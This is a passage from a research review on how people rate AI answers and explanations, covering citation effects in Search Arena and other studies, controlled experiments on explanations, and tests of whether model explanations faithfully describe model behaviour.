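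In Search Arena, people asked their own questions and voted on answers that included citations. Between 18 March and 8 May 2025, Miroyan and colleagues gathered 24,069 conversations and 12,652 votes from a platform with 11,650 users in 136 countries. Users saw answers from two anonymous models with web search, could click on the citations, and could vote at any time for A, B, a tie or "both are bad". The platform placed the models on the left or right at random. It also sometimes put their citations in a standard format, since a company's usual format could have identified its model.

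To check that users weren't voting at random, Miroyan and colleagues had three experts judge 100 comparisons. Excluding ties, the experts agreed with the users 68% of the time, compared with the 50% expected by chance. Some disagreement is natural because only the user knows what the question was for.

Users preferred longer answers (coefficient 0.334) and answers that cited more sources (0.209). Length mattered less when they wanted to look up a fact (0.156). Answers citing Wikipedia did slightly worse, perhaps because its articles are broad and less suited to questions about current events. Arena, which runs the platform, had earlier analyzed about 7,000 votes. When it considered all these features together, only length and the number of citations remained statistically significant, so the preference for citations is unlikely to be just a preference for long answers.

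Miroyan and colleagues then examined whether the citations supported the text, using about 800 conversations. A language model split each answer into claims and used the text of each cited web page to label the page as supporting the claim, contradicting it or irrelevant to it. Human experts checked some of the labels. The coefficient was 0.29 for the number of supporting citations and 0.27 for the number of irrelevant ones. The number of contradicting citations had no significant effect.

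Neither coefficient is the effect of adding one citation. Miroyan and colleagues follow the method in LMSYS's *Does style matter?* (2024), which divides the difference between two answers by their total:

*d* = (A − B) / (A + B)

If one answer has six supporting citations and the other has two, *d* is 4/8 = 0.5, the same as for 30 citations against 10. If only one answer has citations, *d* is 1, the maximum, whether it has one citation or 20. LMSYS chose this formula because a gap of 20 words matters more between answers of 20 and 40 words than between answers of 500 and 520. The method then standardises the values so that one unit is one standard deviation.

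An answer that is one standard deviation ahead in supporting citations, and otherwise evenly matched, therefore has a 57% chance of winning. The chance is also 57%, after rounding, for an answer one standard deviation ahead in irrelevant citations. One irrelevant citation may still be worth more or less than one supporting citation, because the standard deviations may differ.

The similarity of the coefficients is also uncertain. By a rough calculation, each has a margin of error of at least 0.14, even if all 800 conversations had a clear winner. Supporting citations could therefore matter considerably more than irrelevant ones, or somewhat less.

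Still, the result suggests that irrelevant citations didn't put users off, and Miroyan and colleagues worry that the mere presence of citations influences people. Many users may not have opened the links, and an irrelevant page can look convincing from its title. Answers with more citations of any kind may also have covered more ground, and users may have liked that. Experiments that attach random citations to answers can separate these explanations, which votes alone can't do.

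### Newer data from researchers and French users

According to Arena (2026), Search Arena had 183,043 votes on 19 models by 29 January 2026, over 14 times as many as Miroyan and colleagues analysed. In a newer analysis of citations, *On the Role of Citations in Preference Data*, Hou, Daumé and colleagues (2026) studied 12,249 choices from SciArena, where 102 researchers compared answers to scientific questions, and 169 choices from a smaller dataset called ResearchQA. In both datasets, the people judging the answers had access to the cited sources.

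Hou and colleagues separated the number of citations from their diversity, which measures how evenly an answer spreads its citations over different sources. Four citations to four different papers have a diversity of 2. The diversity is 0.81 if three of the four are to the same paper and 0 if all four are. The table shows how an increase of one standard deviation changed an answer's chance of winning, in percentage points.

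| | More citations | More diverse citations |
|---|---|---|
| SciArena | −3.5 | +1.8 |
| ResearchQA | −6.5 | +11.7 |

In Search Arena, by contrast, the coefficient of 0.209 corresponds to a preference of about 5 percentage points for more citations. Researchers may be more critical of citations than the general public, but the studies also measured different things. Miroyan and colleagues counted cited sources. Hou and colleagues estimated the effect of more citations at a given level of diversity, which often means citing the same sources repeatedly. Both results would make sense if people liked a wide range of sources but disliked repeated references to them.

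The ResearchQA voters also noticed when citations in the text didn't match the reference list, a fault readers can spot without opening any source. An increase of one standard deviation in these mismatches lowered an answer's chance of winning by 10.1 points. The estimate is rough because it is based on 169 choices between answers from the same two models.

Zilinskas and colleagues provide newer evidence on presentation. Their data from Compar:IA, released in July 2026, include votes on 116 models. They measured only what each user had seen when voting. The table shows the effect of one answer being one standard deviation ahead of the other on each property, when the two are otherwise evenly matched.

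| Property | Increase in the odds of winning | Chance of winning |
|---|---|---|
| More varied vocabulary | 16.8% | 54% |
| More bold text | 11.0% | 53% |
| Greater length | 8.3% | 52% |

These figures cannot be compared directly with those from Search Arena, because Zilinskas and colleagues standardised the plain difference between answers without first dividing it by their total. Length also mattered much more among short answers, where being one standard deviation longer raised the odds by 44.6%, compared with 6.3% among long answers. This fits the other evidence that people dislike explanations that are too short but gain little from extra length beyond a certain point.

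The dataset also includes 44,870 votes on requests for explanations, which Zilinskas and colleagues identified by keywords. In an analysis that considered only formatting, one standard deviation more bold text raised the odds of winning by 26.7%, and more lists raised them by 14.4%. Nobody has checked how accurately the keywords identify these requests. The estimates would probably be smaller if the analysis accounted for length, as they were for the whole dataset.

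Bold text had less influence in longer conversations. In the analysis that included all the properties, it raised the odds by 15.8% when people voted after one question, but by only 3.1% when they had asked more. Varied vocabulary mattered about as much in both cases. People may rely less on formatting once they have read more of a model's writing. But users decide whether to continue, so those who asked more questions may have differed from the start.

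As with length, the preference for formatting could reflect either a bias or a real difference in quality. Zilinskas and colleagues adjusted the models' rankings for presentation, but the adjusted rankings matched independent tests of ability no better than the original ones. They point out that separating the two possibilities requires an experiment that changes the presentation but not the content.

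## Controlled experiments that change one property

To separate the effect of presentation from that of content, researchers can prepare several versions of an explanation and randomly assign readers to them. Suppose every reader sees the same explanation of the museum's ticket price, but a randomly chosen half also see a link to the notice. With enough readers, the two groups will contain about the same share of sceptics and of people in a hurry. If the group with the link trusts the explanation more, by a margin too large to be chance, the link caused the difference. Researchers can't establish this from votes on a public platform, because answers with more links may also be longer or more often correct.

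Random assignment supports causal conclusions only about differences between the randomly assigned groups. Readers choose whether to open a link, so if those who open it turn out to be less trusting, what they found may have lowered their trust, or they may have opened it because they already had doubts. It is also hard to change only one property. Making an explanation longer, for example, usually adds claims to it.

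### Valid and random citations

In *Citations and Trust in LLM Generated Answers*, Ding, Facciani and colleagues (2025) had 303 people ask a chatbot ten questions of their own and rate their trust in each answer from 1 to 10. GPT-4 wrote the answers, and the website cut them to three sentences. The researchers randomly assigned each person to see no citations, one or five, and the citations to be either valid or random. To find valid citations, a program searched the web for the finished answer and took the top results, so the cited pages could not have influenced what the model wrote. The random citations were pages found for other people's questions.

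| Citations per answer | Average trust (1 to 10) |
|---|---|
| None | 7.73 |
| One | 8.10 |
| Five | 8.17 |

One citation raised trust by 0.37 points. Another four added 0.07, which could easily be chance. (Answers with citations also took slightly longer to appear, because of the search, and some people may have taken the delay as a sign of effort.)

A second analysis adjusted for age, politics and other characteristics. Answers with valid citations scored 0.39 points higher than answers without citations and 0.27 higher than answers with random ones, so random citations scored about 0.13 points higher than none. Ding and colleagues conclude that citations raise trust even when they are random, but by a rough calculation, this difference has a margin of error of at least 0.2, so there may be no gain. The only direct test they report compares answers without citations to answers whose random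 citations participants had checked. The checked answers averaged 7.55, which was not significantly different.

Even the penalty for random citations is less certain than it looks, because the analysis treats about 3,000 ratings as independent although each person gave ten. If 30% of the variation came from some people being more trusting than others, the true margins of error would be nearly twice as large. The benefit of valid citations would still be statistically significant, but the penalty for random ones would not.

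The penalty is also hard to explain. Each citation appeared as a number, and participants saw its web address only if they moved the mouse over it. They did this for 193 of the 1,976 answers with citations, just under 10%. For so few answers to lower the average by 0.27, each would have had to score nearly three points lower. Yet the checked answers with random citations scored only about 0.6 points below the average for all answers with citations. People who checked a random citation also didn't trust later answers less. Some of the penalty may have arisen because less trusting people ended up in the random group.

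In Search Arena, by contrast, voters favoured answers with more irrelevant citations about as much as answers with more supporting ones. Part of this conflict arises because the two studies make different comparisons. The experiment found a penalty for random citations relative to valid ones, whereas the Search Arena data compare answers with more irrelevant citations to answers with fewer. The experiment also detected no harm from random citations when it compared them with no citations.

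The experiment still suggests that people prefer valid citations to random ones, while the platform data suggest they hardly distinguish between supporting and irrelevant ones. One possible reason is that the share of readers who check citations differs, since readers who don't look at a citation can't penalise it. That share varies with the setting. In Ding and colleagues' experiment, 59 of the 101 people who saw five citations checked at least one, compared with 24 of the 96 who saw only one. But checking can't account for much of the penalty, for the reasons above.

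The mismatch may also have been easier to notice in the experiment than in Search Arena. In the experiment, an answer about the distance to the moon might have cited a recipe. An irrelevant page in Search Arena had usually come up in a search related to the user's question, so the user would have had to read it to discover that it didn't support the claim.

Finally, trust differs from preference, since a voter can choose the more thorough of two answers without trusting it more. In the experiment, the number of citations didn't depend on the text, and increasing it from one to five made almost no difference. This suggests that much of the apparent reward for extra citations on the platform is due to the text around them. Researchers could test this by taking otherwise identical answers and adding citations to pages that are on topic but don't support the claim.

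### With and without an explanation

Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025) tested whether having any explanation makes a difference in *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*. They first watched 16 people think aloud as they answered questions with ChatGPT. Nine participants thought its explanations at least partly described how it had reached its answers.

In the main experiment, 308 people each answered eight factual questions with two possible answers, such as whether more than two-thirds of South Americans live in Brazil. Each question came with a prepared reply from a fictional model called Theta. The reply was right or wrong, with or without an explanation, and with or without three links to sources. Each person saw all eight combinations, one per question. GPT-4o wrote the explanations after being asked why the reply's answer was correct, even when it was wrong.

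| | Answer only | Explanation | Sources | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agreed with Theta when it was right | 67.2% | 78.2% | 73.4% | 79.9% |
| Agreed with Theta when it was wrong | 78.2% | 82.8% | 68.2% | 76.9% |
| Confidence in own final answer (1 to 7), Theta right | 4.55 | 5.26 | 5.50 | 5.83 |
| The same, Theta wrong | 4.92 | 5.47 | 5.43 | 5.61 |
| Rated quality of justification (1 to 7), Theta right | 2.58 | 5.52 | 4.45 | 5.99 |
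| The same, Theta wrong | 2.81 | 5.51 | 3.90 | 5.44 |
| Right final answers overall | 44.5% | 47.7% | 52.6% | 51.5% |

The last row averages the results for right and wrong replies. The scores are low partly because Kim and colleagues chose questions that fewer than half of the people in a pilot study had answered correctly.

An explanation roughly doubled the rated quality of the justification but improved overall accuracy by only about three percentage points. When answers came without sources, people rated the justifications for wrong answers about as highly as those for right ones (5.51 and 5.52). Explanations made people agree more with Theta whether it was right or wrong. Links alone got lower ratings than explanations but led to the highest accuracy, because people agreed less often with wrong answers.

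Theta was wrong half the time, far more often than a current model would be on most factual questions. If people behaved the same way with a better model, adding an explanation to the links would improve their overall accuracy once the model was right more than about 57% of the time, though they would still accept more of its mistakes than they would with links alone. The result therefore doesn't show that designers should remove explanations and keep only the links.

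The explanations contained up to 180 words of facts, so their measured effect combines the effects of length, information and being given any reason at all. Everyone saw answers with and without explanations, so those without may also have looked worse by comparison. In written comments, 28 people said they went against Theta when it gave no explanation, even though a missing explanation did not indicate whether its answer was right.

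People opened at least one source about 26% of the time when they had the chance, but 189 of the 308 never did. The 26% rate is higher than in the citation experiment, perhaps because participants had to find the right answer instead of rating their trust. When Theta was wrong, those who opened a source answered correctly 37.0% of the time, compared with 24.2% for those who didn't. Participants chose whether to click, so some of this gap may be because more careful people opened sources. The links also led to real, relevant pages, and worse sources might not have helped.

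Three of the 12 explanations for wrong answers contradicted themselves. One supported the claim that more than two-thirds of South Americans live in Brazil, but then gave populations of about 213 million for Brazil and 430 million for the continent. The next table compares these three with the consistent explanations.

| Explanation for a wrong answer | Agreed with Theta | Rated quality of justification (1 to 7) |
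|---|---|---|
| Consistent | 83.3% | 5.59 |
| Self-contradictory | 69.7% | 5.13 |

People evidently noticed some of the contradictions, although most still agreed with the answer. But the contradictions had arisen by accident in three questions, which may have been easier than the others. The explanations also revealed the right answer. One stated that skin contains a higher percentage of water than lungs, but gave the figures as 64% for skin and 83% for lungs. Readers may have been responding to the correct figures as much as to the incoherence.

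### Length and confidence

In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024) asked people to read a model's explanation of its answer and estimate the probability that the answer was right. The multiple-choice and trivia questions were difficult, so most participants had to judge by the text. In one experiment, 122 people read explanations as the models normally wrote them. In another, 179 people read explanations of three lengths, with wording that expressed low, medium or high certainty.

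Longer explanations made people more confident in the models' answers. The extra text could not have made the answers more accurate, because the models answered first and explained their answers only in response to a second prompt. Even with ordinary explanations, people tended to overestimate the accuracy of the models, which were right on 50% to 63% of the questions.

This is stronger evidence about length than the correlations in rating studies and platform votes, because the researchers set the length. But the longer explanations probably contained more facts, and readers may have been responding to those rather than to the number of words. Readers can also find a long explanation convincing but tedious, so their confidence in it doesn't show that they liked it.

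Changing how certain the explanations sounded was more useful. Steyvers and colleagues measured a model's confidence as the probability it gives to its chosen answer being right, which users don't normally see. When the wording at the start of the explanation matched this probability, people's estimates came closer to the models' real accuracy and distinguished better between right and wrong answers. Explaining uncertainty, as the fact-checkers wanted their tools to do, can therefore improve people's judgement, at least when the model's confidence is a good guide to its accuracy.

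### Empty and informative explanations

In the experiment by Shymanski et al., some explanations contained useful information and others only seemed to. The 189 participants chose when people should start claiming US Social Security, the public pension, to receive the most money over their lifetimes. Claiming later brings higher monthly payments, but for fewer years. Participants practised on ten cases and then took a test on ten more without help. During practice, one group saw only the best claiming ages and their own errors. The other two groups also received explanations written by the researchers.

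For someone who should wait until 70, the empty explanation was that filing at 70 brings the most benefits in the long run. The informative explanation was that the person has a long lifespan and should therefore file later to increase the monthly payments. Only the informative explanation gives a rule that can help with the next case.

On the test, the average error was 2.52 years after informative explanations, 3.05 after empty ones and 2.87 after none. The informative group did significantly better than the group with empty explanations. Its advantage over the group with no explanations was smaller, and was statistically significant for the bonuses people earned for accurate answers but not for their errors.

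Both groups were about equally satisfied with the agent that gave the explanations. Shymanski et al. tested whether the groups' ratings were within half a point of each other on a seven-point scale, and the result only just passed. Two of the three statements in this measure were about enjoying the agent or working with it, which may be why the ratings didn't reflect the difference in content.

Participants also rated statements about whether the explanations had helped them understand the cases. Informative explanations tended to get higher ratings, but the study could not establish whether the ratings differed or were equal. People who made smaller errors on the test also gave higher ratings. However, they had already seen their errors when they rated the explanations, so they may have credited the explanations for a good result. Asking people specifically whether an explanation helped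 them may still detect useful content better than asking how satisfied they were in general.

### Explanations that mention the reader's history

The film-recommendation study by Wardatzky and colleagues compared explanations that differed in both length and content. Feng, Feuerriegel and Shrestha (2025), in *Contextualizing Recommendation Explanations with LLMs*, kept the length similar. They randomly assigned 759 people to recommendations with no explanation, a generic one about the film, or a contextualised one that linked the film to others the person had seen. GPT-4 Turbo wrote the explanations. Participants rated several statements from 1 to 7, and the table groups these statements by topic.

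| | No explanation | Generic | Contextualised |
|---|---|---|---|
| Understanding and trust | 4.94 | 4.97 | 5.38 |
| Appeal and ease of choosing | 5.05 | 4.99 | 5.19 |
| Help in judging the film | 5.32 | 5.34 | 5.44 |
| Willingness to watch it | 4.61 | 4.36 | 4.85 |

Contextualised explanations most clearly improved understanding and trust. One participant said in an interview that she trusted the explanation because it included references to films she had seen and was accurate about the characters. She could check this form of groundedness from memory.

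The smaller differences are less certain. Feng and colleagues' basic tests compare 2,716 ratings without accounting for the fact that each person could give up to ten. In their second analysis, which does account for this, contextualised explanations still increased understanding, trust and willingness to watch, but no longer had a significant effect on the other two measures. The drop in willingness to watch after a generic explanation was also no longer significant. Generic explanations therefore seem to have added little, but the evidence that they made people less willing to watch is weak.

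The study measured people's willingness to watch a film, not whether they watched or enjoyed it. Willingness to watch measures how persuasive an explanation is, but a persuasive explanation can lead people to watch a film that doesn't suit them. The system also had data only on which films people had seen, not which ones they had liked. An explanation could therefore cite a film's resemblance to one the reader hated as a reason to watch it.

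### Contrast and selectivity

People often explain an event by contrasting it with something that might have happened instead, and they select a few causes. Many researchers therefore recommend that AI explanations do the same. *Human-centered explanation does not fit all* (Ahn, Lin and colleagues, 2025) tested this recommendation on 698 people in 2022. Each person was randomly assigned one of six scenarios and ranked six explanations of the AI's decision, all written by the researchers. In one scenario, a bank's AI system had refused a loan.

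| Explanation of the refusal | Compares the applicant with | Causes given |
|---|---|---|
| Complete | Nobody | All |
| Counterfactual | Herself, if her situation were different | As few as possible |
| Contrast with another person | Someone who got a loan | As few as possible |
| Contrast with the past | Herself, when she got a loan | As few as possible |
| Similar case, brief | Someone else who was refused | As few as possible |
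| Similar case, detailed | Someone else who was refused | All |

Across the six scenarios, people ranked the complete explanation highest overall and for being detailed, understandable, useful and trustworthy. They ranked the brief similar case lowest. They found it harder to pick out what mattered in the complete explanation, but still felt it helped them most to understand the decision. By contrast, in the 2022 survey by Liao and colleagues, respondents placed completeness near the bottom when they thought about making a decision with an AI's help. People may value detail more when they see it in a short example, or when the decision is about them.

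The loan scenario was an exception. In it, people preferred the counterfactual, which said that the applicant could have got the loan with a job and an income above a certain level, and the comparison with a successful applicant.

As the table shows, no explanation that contrasted the decision with a different outcome listed all the causes. The experiment therefore can't show whether people liked the complete explanation for its detail or for lacking a comparison. The two similar cases come closest to isolating detail. The detailed one did better, but it also stressed what the two applicants had in common, while the brief one stressed how they differed.

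The choice of causes mattered too. In written comments, 135 people gave a particular factor as a reason for their ranking. In the loan scenario, these were mostly employment and income, the same factors the contrastive explanations cited. The complete explanation also listed the applicant's sex, marital status and other personal details, which some participants objected to. People may therefore have preferred the short explanations because they named a plausible cause or left out irrelevant ones, and not because of the contrast.

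Participants only ranked the explanations, so the study shows which ones they felt they understood, but not whether they could have predicted another decision or improved an application.

### Interactive displays of reasoning

Researchers can also keep the reasoning the same and change how it appears on screen. In *Improving Human Verification of LLM Reasoning through Interactive Explanation Interfaces*, Zhou, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) asked university students to check ten solutions to school maths problems. Each student saw one of four formats, assigned at random: ordinary text, highlighted text that appeared step by step, simplified program code, or a diagram linking each value to the next. The analysis covered 125 students.

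| | Ordinary text | Step-by-step text | Code | Diagram |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Solutions judged correctly as right or wrong | 73.5% | 80.6% | 82.5% | 85.6% |
| Faulty step identified | 66.1% | 79.3% | 80.1% | 85.2% |
| Seconds per solution | 64.7 | 59.5 | 60.1 | 57.9 |

All three interactive formats did significantly better than ordinary text on the first two measures, but not on speed. Students also rated the interactive formats higher for engagement and satisfaction, though their ratings didn't fully match performance. They found the code format the most engaging and preferred the step-by-step text for studying maths, but the diagram had the highest accuracy.

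The first row is weak evidence because nine of the ten solutions were wrong. Someone who called every solution wrong would have scored 90%, better than the average for any format. Finding the faulty step is a better test because the solutions had four to seven steps, so a random guess would succeed at most a quarter of the time. The paper gives the same test statistic for accuracy, finding the faulty step and speed, so at least two of these are probably copying errors. The separate comparisons between formats, which have different statistics, still favour the interactive formats.

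These formats changed several things at once. They put the problem beside the solution, gave each quantity its own colour and added a short summary of the important numbers. The summary alone could help someone notice when a solution used the wrong number. An experiment that added these features one at a time could show which of them helped.

By contrast, the structured traces that Schröppel tested received higher ratings but did not improve performance. Their extra length may explain why the results differ, since Zhou and colleagues based all four formats on the same reasoning. The two studies also used different mixes of problems. Half of the solutions in Schröppel's study were correct, so calling every solution wrong would have scored only 50%.

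The drop in accuracy that Schröppel found has a margin of error of about 11 percentage points, so a small benefit is still possible. But the people with structured traces, who found their explanations more useful, were if anything less likely to catch a mistake. Only 13 of the 37 recognised at least one of the two wrong solutions, compared with 24 of the 43 people with ordinary traces.

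## Faithfulness tests: do well-rated explanations describe what the model did?

In the museum example, a model that applied the ticket rules and a model that picked the only price in the notice gave the same explanation. The mother might be able to tell them apart by asking another question, such as what two adult residents would pay on a Saturday. The explanation implies 24 euros. The model that applied the rules should give that answer, while the other would probably say 12 again.

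In most tests of faithfulness, researchers change something, use the explanation to predict how the model will respond, and check whether it responds that way, without needing anyone to rate the explanation.

### Changing the input or the reasoning

Perturbation tests make a small, deliberate change to the input. Doi, Isonuma and Yanaka (2025), in *Investigating Training and Generalization in Faithful Self-Explanations of Large Language Models*, had models classify short texts, such as "I hate waking up early", and then explain each answer in one of three ways:

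- name the most important word ("hate"), which the researchers then blanked out
- copy the text with the most important word blanked out
- edit the text so that the answer would change ("I love waking up early")

The model then classified the edited text in a new session, and the explanation passed if the answer changed. For two versions of Tulu 2, an old model, between 5% and 32% of one-word explanations passed, depending on the task and the type of explanation.

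The test is very strict, so these low pass rates are less bad than they look. Doi and colleagues also tried removing each word in turn to find the one that most affected the model's confidence in its answer. In a test on the sentiment of tweets, blanking out even that word changed the answer only 30% to 34% of the time, so a model that always named its most influential word would fail about two times in three. Many texts contain several clues, and removing any one of them leaves the answer unchanged. Training on these words raised the smaller model's pass rate for naming them from 12% to 30%, which is close to the limit.

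Other tests add text. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) uses one that inserts random adjectives before nouns. If an insertion changes the answer, the new explanation should mention the inserted word, because that word affected the answer. If the answer stays the same, the test can't be used to judge the explanation. A related test plants a cue that pushes the model towards a particular answer, then checks whether the explanation mentions the cue.

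Researchers can also edit a reasoning trace by cutting it short, rewording it or inserting a mistake, and then let the model continue. If they insert a mistake in a step that seemed essential and the answer stays the same, the model may not have relied on that step, or it may have corrected the mistake.

### Objections to perturbation tests

A model's answer can change for reasons unrelated to the explanation. Models usually choose their words partly at random, so the same question can get different answers. They also react to changes in wording that leave the meaning intact. *Compared to What?* (2026) therefore argues for comparing each test with a harmless paraphrase. Suppose a model assesses 100 patients and says each time that the patient's age was decisive. These invented results show why the comparison matters:

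| What the researchers did | Answers that changed |
|---|---|
| Asked the same question again | 6 of 100 |
| Reworded the question | 14 of 100 |
| Changed the patient's age | 20 of 100 |

Age seems to have changed 20 answers, but rewording alone changed 14, so age may account for only about six. If the model always chose its most likely next word, its answers would no longer vary randomly, but they would still be sensitive to wording.

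The altered inputs may also be unnatural. A sentence with a random adjective or a blank in it is unlike most of what people write, and Herrewijnen and colleagues warn that a model may refuse to answer it. Inputs written by another model may instead contain hidden patterns that influence the answer.

Herrewijnen and colleagues also object that a model may ignore the input and answer from what it learned in training. A model that had learned the museum's prices might answer 12 euros even without the notice. They accept that this could count as evidence of unfaithfulness, which seems right if the explanation attributes the answer to the notice. But the model might have used both the notice and what it learned in training, when either would have been enough. Removing the notice would then not change the answer, even though the model had used it.

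Tests that plant a cue have become less informative because these cues change newer models' answers less often. If a cue never changes the answer, the explanation has no influence to disclose.

Even a well-designed perturbation test measures only the model's behaviour. *Right Answer, Wrong Reason* (2026) removes text from clinical cases and records whether the model's answer changes. It describes its measure as a test of sensitivity to the input, not of the model's internal mechanism.

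### Simulatability and its formula

Hase and Bansal (2020), in *Evaluating Explainable AI*, tested simulatability, which is how well people can predict a model's other answers, in two ways. In forward simulation, people study examples with explanations and then predict the model's answers to new inputs. In counterfactual simulation, they see one input with the model's answer and an explanation, then predict the model's answer to an altered version of that input.

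The percentage of correct predictions means little by itself, because people can often guess without an explanation. Researchers therefore measure accuracy with and without it, and the difference is the simulatability gain. Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, divide this by the largest gain possible:

normalised gain = (accuracy with explanation − accuracy without) / (1 − accuracy without)

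Here are three invented sets of explanations:

| | Accuracy without | Accuracy with | Gain | Normalised gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Set A | 70% | 79% | 9 points | 9/30 = 30% |
| Set B | 90% | 93% | 3 points | 3/10 = 30% |
| Set C | 70% | 64% | −6 points | −6/30 = −20% |

Sets A and B each eliminate 30% of the errors people would otherwise have made, although A's gain in percentage points is three times B's. Set C misleads people more often than it helps them. The measure becomes erratic when people already guess well without an explanation. If their accuracy is already 98%, one more correct prediction in 100 adds 50 percentage points to the normalised gain.

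Random variation in the model's answers limits this measure too. Suppose someone who always predicted the model's most common answer would be right only 94% of the time. If accuracy without the explanation is 70%, the normalised gain cannot exceed 24/30, or 80%, however faithful the explanations are.

The choice of altered questions also matters. Mayne and colleagues discuss a model that answers that a hummingbird is heavier than a pea, with the explanation that the hummingbird weighs 2 grams and the pea 1 gram. Asking whether a pea weighs the same as a dollar bill is a poor test of this explanation, because the model's answer depends on the weight it assigns to a dollar bill, which the explanation doesn't mention.

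Readers can't predict a longer text word for word, so *Counterfactual Simulatability of LLM Explanations for Generation Tasks* (2025) has them infer a range of possible outputs and counts the prediction as correct if the model's output falls within it. For example, someone who reads that a model's summaries always mention the cost of a project can expect the next summary to include one.

Simulatability differs from faithfulness. The carrying method taught in schools correctly predicts the sum of any two numbers, but it misdescribes how Claude 3.5 Haiku added 36 and 59. A complete printout of a model's internal numbers would describe the model perfectly without helping a person predict anything. Simulatability is most useful for catching unfaithful explanations, because if an explanation clearly implies one answer and the model gives another, the explanation has at least left something out.

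### Ratings and plausibility compared with simulatability

Hase and Bansal were among the first to check whether people's ratings of explanations match how much the explanations help. They ran 39 tests with 32 trained undergraduates, using small models that judged film reviews or predicted whether someone earned more than $50,000 a year. The explanations were mostly lists of influential words or features, similar cases and simple rules, unlike the written reasons that language models give today. When people had to predict the model's answer to an altered input, half of the alterations changed the answer, so people could not do well by always predicting that it would stay the same.

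Participants also rated from 1 to 7 whether each explanation showed why the system "thought what it did". Higher ratings were not clearly associated with more accurate predictions. A rise in rating from 4 to 5 was associated with a change in accuracy of between −2.9 and +5.2 percentage points for film reviews, and between −2.6 and +5.3 for income.

Hase and Bansal point out that this doesn't prove there is no relationship. At the upper end of the estimated range, each extra point on the rating scale would go with about 5 percentage points more accuracy, so an explanation rated 7 would go with roughly 30 percentage points more than one rated 1. Ratings would then be quite useful, but the study was too small to distinguish this possibility from ratings that predict nothing.

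In *Do Models Explain Themselves?*, Chen, Zhong and colleagues (2023) asked a similar question about written explanations by GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. In one case, GPT-4 said it would be hard to get a bacon sandwich in Casablanca because people in Muslim-majority Morocco don't commonly eat pork. A reader would expect GPT-4 to say that pork belly is hard to find there too, but it said the opposite. The explanation was coherent and plausible, but it misled readers about how the model would answer.

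To measure this across many questions, Chen and colleagues used two properties:

- *Precision* is the share of altered questions on which the model gives the answer that its explanation implies. It leaves out questions for which the explanation implies no answer.
- *Generality* is one minus the average similarity between the questions that remain. It is higher when an explanation applies to a wider variety of questions.

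On yes/no questions that require several facts, precision averaged about 80%. Explanations written before the answer did no better overall than those written after it. When Chen and colleagues forced the model to justify the answer it had rejected, precision fell from 83% to 38%, so the measure does detect bad explanations. But they didn't measure how well people predict without an explanation, so it is hard to say how much the explanations helped.

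Chen and colleagues also had people rate the explanations' plausibility. For each question, they compared the ratings and precision of four explanations, two from each model. The average correlation between plausibility and precision was 0.01 or 0.02, depending on the statistic, whereas different people's plausibility ratings correlated at about 0.38. Chen and colleagues conclude that noise can't explain the lack of correlation.

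That conclusion is too strong, because the 0.38 reflects noise in the plausibility ratings but not in precision. The researchers generated ten altered questions per explanation and could use slightly under 60% of them, or about six. One different answer therefore changes an explanation's precision by about 17 percentage points. This much noise could hide a modest correlation, though probably not a strong one. The study gives good reason to doubt that plausibility is a reliable guide to precision, but it doesn't show that the two are unrelated.

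### Trust in deliberately false explanations

In *Why Would You Suggest That?*, Sharma, Siu and colleagues (2024) asked 99 people to imagine they were reporters choosing headlines with an AI assistant's help. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 wrote the suggestions in 11 styles, some with no explanation, some with an ordinary one, and some with one that the model had been told to make false. Participants rated each response on its own from 1 to 5, then ranked groups of responses by trustworthiness.

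When people rated responses individually, their trust did not differ significantly between styles. Most people trusted all of them, including those with false explanations. When people compared the responses, they ranked false explanations below ordinary post-hoc ones, but still above a response that gave no reasons and only claimed to have thought carefully.

People usually see one response at a time, so the individual ratings are closer to everyday use than rankings. But most ratings were near the top of the scale, which would have made small differences hard to detect, so people may not have trusted every style equally. A ranking makes people choose an order even if they barely care about the difference.

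Sharma and colleagues also assumed that the ordinary explanations reflected the models' reasoning, which they acknowledge may be wrong, so the study doesn't strictly compare faithful explanations with unfaithful ones. Participants couldn't see the models' reasoning. They may have ranked the false explanations lower because those explanations were less relevant, one of the faults participants mentioned in their comments. Seeing explanations side by side can help people spot a clumsy invention, but they might still prefer a plausible false one.

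### Readers' guesses about reasoning traces

A reasoning trace seems to show which steps led to which. Levy, Elyoseph and Goldberg (2025), in *Humans Perceive Wrong Narratives from AI Reasoning Texts*, tested whether readers can tell. They took traces by DeepSeek R1 and Qwen3 for 15 easy school maths problems and looked for dependencies between sentences:

1. Pick a target sentence in the trace.
2. Delete one earlier sentence and keep everything else before the target.
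3. Have the model write the next sentence again, always choosing its most likely words.
4. If the new sentence differs in meaning from the target, the target depended on the deleted sentence.

A language model judged whether the meaning differed, and the researchers kept only clear cases. They then showed 80 people a target sentence and four earlier sentences, exactly one of which had changed the target when deleted. Participants also saw how the target would begin without that sentence. Each person answered 50 questions.

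Participants were right 29% of the time, compared with the 25% expected from guessing, and nobody scored above 48%. People who spent longer on a question did no better, and neither did those with a scientific background or more AI experience.

One example suggests why the task was so difficult. The model had to work out how far James runs in a week if he runs three 60-metre sprints three times a week, and the target sentence was "Each sprint is 60 meters." The right choice was "Hmm, let me break this down step by step", because without it the model began the next sentence differently. The earlier sentence restating the problem is a natural choice because it includes the 60 metres, but deleting it made no difference, since the model could still read that number in the problem itself.

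The test therefore measures what affects the next sentence, which is not always what supports the answer. A reader who picks the restatement has correctly found where the number appears in the argument. Deleting sentences one at a time also misses dependencies on information that the trace states twice. The study shows that people can't infer a trace's causal structure by reading it, but not that they misunderstand the maths or that the final answers depended on remarks like "Hmm".

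Accuracy also differed widely between the models. Participants were right about 38% of the time for DeepSeek R1 but only 21% for Qwen3, which is worse than guessing. This gap may reflect the particular questions used, since each model had only about 25 and the analysis didn't account for differences between questions. On the 25 questions where at least half the participants agreed, their choice was right 10 times, compared with about six expected by chance. (The paper's abstract gives a slightly higher share.) Readers may have some insight into traces, but agreement among them is poor evidence that they are right.

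A companion paper, *State over Tokens* (Levy, Elyoseph and colleagues, 2025), uses an analogy to show how a trace can help a model without explaining what the model did. In the analogy, you are solving a problem on a whiteboard, but you lose your memory every ten seconds. Each time, you can read the board and add one word. You would write down intermediate results but not every calculation behind them, and you might use private abbreviations. You would need the board to solve the problem, yet someone who read it afterwards could easily misunderstand what you had done. A model likewise depends on the text so far to carry its work from one word to the next, but that text need not describe all of the work.

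### Asking people to rate faithfulness

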